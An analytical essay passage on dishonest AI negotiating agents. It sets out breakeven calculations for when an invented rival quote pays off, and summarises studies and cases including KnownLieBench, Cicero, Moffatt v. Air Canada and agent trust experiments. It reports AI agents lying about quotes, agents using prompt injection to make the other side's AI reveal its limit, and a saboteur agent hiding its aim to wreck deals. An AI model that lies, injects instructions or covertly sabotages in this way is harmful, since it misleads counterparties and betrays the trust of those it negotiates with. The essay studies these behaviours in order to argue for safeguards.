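Suppose a shop's purchasing agent invents a rival quote and saves $200 on one order. The shop orders from this wholesaler every month, and each later order is worth $60 more to it than buying from the next-best supplier. There is a 90 per cent chance each month that the relationship continues. The expected number of later orders is therefore:

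0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

Losing the wholesaler would cost the shop 9 × $60 = $540. If the wholesaler leaves for good after discovering the lie, and d is the probability of discovery, honesty pays when:

d × $540 > $200, or d > 0.37

In KnownLieBench, language models playing trusting customers caught 32 per cent of the lies told under business pressure, and those playing suspicious customers caught 72 per cent. At those rates, the agent would profit by lying to trusting wholesalers but not to suspicious ones. Because the customers were simulated, the figures only illustrate how close the choice between lying and honesty can be.

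| What happens if the shop is caught | Cost to the shop | Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler leaves for good | $540 | 37% |
| The wholesaler leaves and recovers the $200 | $740 | 27% |
| The wholesaler only buys and sells less with the shop | about $225 | 89% |
| The wholesaler leaves, but was only 50% likely to continue each month | $60 | Never |
| It was a one-off deal, and the shop repays the $200 | $200 | Never (it breaks even at 100%) |
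| It was a one-off deal, and nothing happens | $0 | Never |

The third row is for a wholesaler who reacts like the participants in the study by Schweitzer and colleagues. In the long run, lies reduced the share who trusted their partner from 89 to 52 per cent, a fall of about 42 per cent. If being caught loses a liar only 42 per cent of its future business, honesty is more profitable only when the liar expects to be caught nearly every time. Forgiveness may be good for the wholesaler, who keeps a useful customer, but it weakens the incentive to be honest, which protects everyone else.

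In a one-off market, such as the sale of a used car between strangers, a liar has no future business to lose. Making caught liars repay the gain doesn't deter lying either, because undetected liars keep the money. If a lie gains $200 and has a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a caught liar would have to pay more than $200 / 0.32 = $625 in total to make honesty the better choice.

Cheap new identities can turn a long relationship into a series of one-off deals. If the shop can register its agent under another name for $50 and win the same wholesaler back, being caught costs $50 instead of $540, and honesty is never the more profitable choice. Wholesalers could protect themselves by treating every newcomer as a possible liar under a new name, but that would penalize honest newcomers too. A deposit that newcomers forfeit after a proved lie would be fairer, although it would still tie up the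 money of people who can least afford it.

The European requirement to name the person behind the agent could help people link a bad record to the company, whatever its chatbot is called. The European Commission suggests that agents could carry electronic credentials that prove their identity and authority. A company could still hide its record by setting up a new legal entity, but that is slower and more expensive than renaming a chatbot.

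Sharing information strengthens the incentive to be honest far more. Suppose the same agent gains $200 by lying to each of ten wholesalers, and all ten leave if any one of them discovers the lie and tells the rest. If each wholesaler independently has a chance d of discovering the lie, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − d)¹⁰, which passes 37 per cent when d is only about 4.5 per cent. A company would undo this effect if it settled complaints on condition that the customer keeps quiet, so a marketplace that wants honest agents should forbid such terms and publish proven lies.

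These calculations treat the deployer as one party with one set of interests. In practice, the agent's vendor may advertise how much the agent saves, while the shop using it suffers when a wholesaler leaves. A shop that pays the vendor a share of the savings rewards it for lies that could drive away the shop's suppliers.

### Proving a lie and putting it right

A wholesaler who suspects that a quote was invented can ask the rival distributor, but usually can't see what information the agent had. A useful record would therefore include not only the messages but also the agent's instructions, the model version, and the documents the agent had when it made each factual claim, all with reliable timestamps. Then the wholesaler, or someone both sides accept, could check whether the agent had a quote on file when it mentioned one. Records of this kind allowed Park and colleagues to argue that Cicero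 had planned an attack before it promised England protection.

The company has a reason to keep poor records, since good ones may prove the case against it. Each side should therefore get its own copy of the conversation. It would also help if the company agreed in advance to treat any quote it could not produce as invented, so that missing records would count against it. Both measures take little effort for an agent that works in text, though some quotes are confidential, and an independent person might have to inspect those.

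A customer's screenshot of a chatbot's answer was important in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said that customers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

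The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to show that the chatbot meant to deceive anyone. This helps people misled by software, because intent is the hardest part of an AI's lie to prove. But the case concerned a mistaken answer about a policy, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The ruling does not settle how a court would treat an invented rival bid in a negotiation between two businesses.

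Disclosing that an agent is an AI does not excuse misleading statements it makes afterwards. The European Commission notes that Article 50 applies alongside consumer law, which already prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics. A chatbot that correctly identifies itself as an AI but then lies about a car's condition meets the disclosure requirement and still violates consumer law.

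Once someone has proved a lie, the company should at least correct it with everyone who heard it. A correction is enough only if nobody has acted on the lie yet. If the wholesaler has agreed to sell 1,000 bags of crisps for 20 cents less each but has not delivered them, the company should let the wholesaler cancel, return to the old price or keep the deal, because the wholesaler is the one who was misled. After the shop has sold the crisps, the deal can't be reopened, so the remedy has to be money, starting with the $200 discount.

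The $200 compensates the wholesaler, but lying is still profitable, as the table shows. Removing the profit requires a further payment, or repayment to every supplier who heard the same lie, as in the earlier example of the three suppliers. The argument for either remedy is mainly about incentives, since no study of amends tested a negotiator that had lied.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

Giving the agent less freedom might prevent some lies, since a person who approves each message can stop a false one, but it may also lose some of the benefit of using an agent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of sharing the work, all using the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

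In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On each turn, players chose whether to use the help or act alone.

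| Kind of help | Share who would choose it again | Change in the group's gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | – |

The gains are fractions of the most the group could have earned, and the changes are relative to groups without AI, which averaged 0.537. Access to the delegate raised the group's gains by about 16 per cent, but fewer than a fifth of players wanted it again. People seem to have reduced the value of the adviser and coach by ignoring them or making their proposals more cautious. Players with a coach stuck to their original decision to accept or refuse an offer 96 per cent of the time, even when the coach disagreed.

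The delegate's advantage is less certain than it looks. The increase was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment. Zhu and colleagues say both experiments paid $10 plus a bonus, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the earlier one, reports a base payment of $4. The time limit may have favoured the delegate too. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and the model took about 11 of them to respond, so players using the adviser or coach had less time to consider its response.

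How much a person gains by delegating is also unclear. In games with a delegate, players who never used it for a proposal earned slightly more than those who did (0.218 against 0.201). The players who never used it may have been better bargainers who chose to play by themselves, or they may have benefited from the delegates' generous offers. Either way, these figures don't show that delegation mainly benefits the person who delegates.

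Nobody could see who was using AI, so the experiment measured delegation without the penalty for being an AI. Access to the delegate raised the average individual's gains by about 16 per cent. Players in the three-player game lost slightly more than that when they were labelled as AI. The games are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but disclosure could plausibly wipe out the gain.

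Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the agent's move goes ahead after a short delay unless its user stops it. To keep the agent honest, it would make sense to ask the user to check facts rather than prices. Users who review every offer may make the agent more timid, as players did with the adviser, but they can answer a question like "The agent is about to say that another supplier quoted $0.60. Is that true?" This would not stop users who want the agent to lie, but it would keep them from leaving the details to the machine, which Köbis and colleagues found makes cheating easier.

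### A friendly manner

A deployer also chooses how the agent behaves. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Another model then scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy).

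Warm agents reached agreement more often, and the agents they faced rated the experience more highly. But warm agents got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents still earned more overall because a slightly worse deal was better than none. People wrote the agents' instructions freely, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways too.

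For a company that wants long relationships, this is a reason to prefer a warm agent. But a warm agent doesn't necessarily deserve more trust. The ratings came right after the bargaining, before anyone could have checked what the agent had said, and a dishonest agent can easily be friendly. In week-long chats run by Gressel and colleagues, people trusted the attentive AI more than the human, even though the AI was lying about being a person. A warm agent that isn't barred from making false statements could therefore gain more trust than it deserves.

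Vaccaro and colleagues also report that some agents did well through prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other side's AI treats as an instruction. For example, an agent might insert a line telling the other agent to reveal its limit. This can work without any person believing something false, so a rule against lying to people would not cover it. A ban on dishonest tactics should explicitly include prompt injection, and anyone who uses a delegate should ask how well it resists such messages.

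### Can an agent remember whom to trust?

When people delegate a negotiation, they often miss the experience that would teach them whom to trust, because the agent receives any false quotes and they don't. The agent would then have to keep track of who is trustworthy on their behalf. Two recent studies tested whether language models can do this, but neither involved people.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row, each with five issues, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and gave respectable reasons for its objections. After each project, the others scored one another for trust, and only those scores carried over to the next project.

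The honest agents quickly identified the saboteur. In the main version, by the fifth project, 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments gave it the lowest score. But this did not help them reach agreement unless they also had advice on using the scores. In a version with one tough bargainer, agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast agreed in 45.5 per cent of negotiations without scores, 35.5 to 45 per cent with scores alone, and 58 to 68.5 per cent with scores and advice.

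The agents' recorded reasoning suggests why the scores were not enough. Some honest agents assumed that the untrustworthy one would vote against a deal, concluded that the deal was lost, and voted against it themselves, even though they could have passed it without that agent's vote. People can make the same mistake when they abandon an auction because one bidder is dishonest.

Some of the improvement came from the advice itself. With random scores and the same advice, the Grok agents agreed in 55.5 per cent of negotiations, which was not significantly more than without scores. Agreement was up to 13 percentage points higher with accurate scores than with random ones in this version. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur at least as well by some methods but benefited less from the information. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that assesses others accurately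 will also use those assessments sensibly.

A simple scoring method did about as well as the models' own judgement. The models reported good and bad behaviour, and a program calculated trust with essentially the counting formula used earlier for the trust game, except that older evidence gradually counted for less. With Sarker and colleagues' discount, behaviour from ten projects ago has about a third of the weight of the latest. The advantage for a client is being able to inspect the score and see what changed it.

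On their own, models can react oddly to failures. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) teamed three copies of a model with a scripted teammate to solve puzzles and escape from a room. Checking a teammate's work cost a coin, and submitting a wrong answer was fatal. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked than a version of it with no memory of earlier games. With a reliable teammate, four of the six models reduced their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent.

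After the teammate made a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its later checks at that teammate's puzzle, compared with 7 per cent for the version without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.1 checks a game after the same mistake, compared with 1.3 when the teammate was always reliable, but it spread the extra checks over the whole team. In a negotiation, a delegate with that habit might respond to one supplier's deception by becoming harder on innocent suppliers too, without its client knowing.

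Timing also affected the models' reactions, probably more than it should. When the teammate failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that teammate's puzzle. When the same two failures were four games apart, it aimed 24 per cent there, about the same as if there had been no failure. With a negotiator, failures that are further apart could be more worrying, because two false statements months apart suggest a habit, while two in one week may have a single cause, such as an outdated price list. However, Chen ran only five to ten series of games for each condition, and the failures were errors by a cooperative teammate rather than lies.

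Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates almost six times a game, however reliable they were, yet its agents survived less often than any other model's. Nearly all their deaths came from the game's penalty for not submitting an answer in time. Chen invented the penalty, but real offers expire too, and an agent that verifies everything before responding will miss some of them.

These results favour keeping a record of each counterpart's checked statements in a file outside the model, and giving the agent explicit rules for using it. The file should identify each counterpart by company rather than by chatbot name, and note which model the chatbot runs on if known. It should also be open to correction, because with one scoring method in the study by Sarker and colleagues, Gemini ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10 per cent of comparisons. A supplier misjudged in this way would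 get worse terms from the agent and would not know why unless someone showed it the file.
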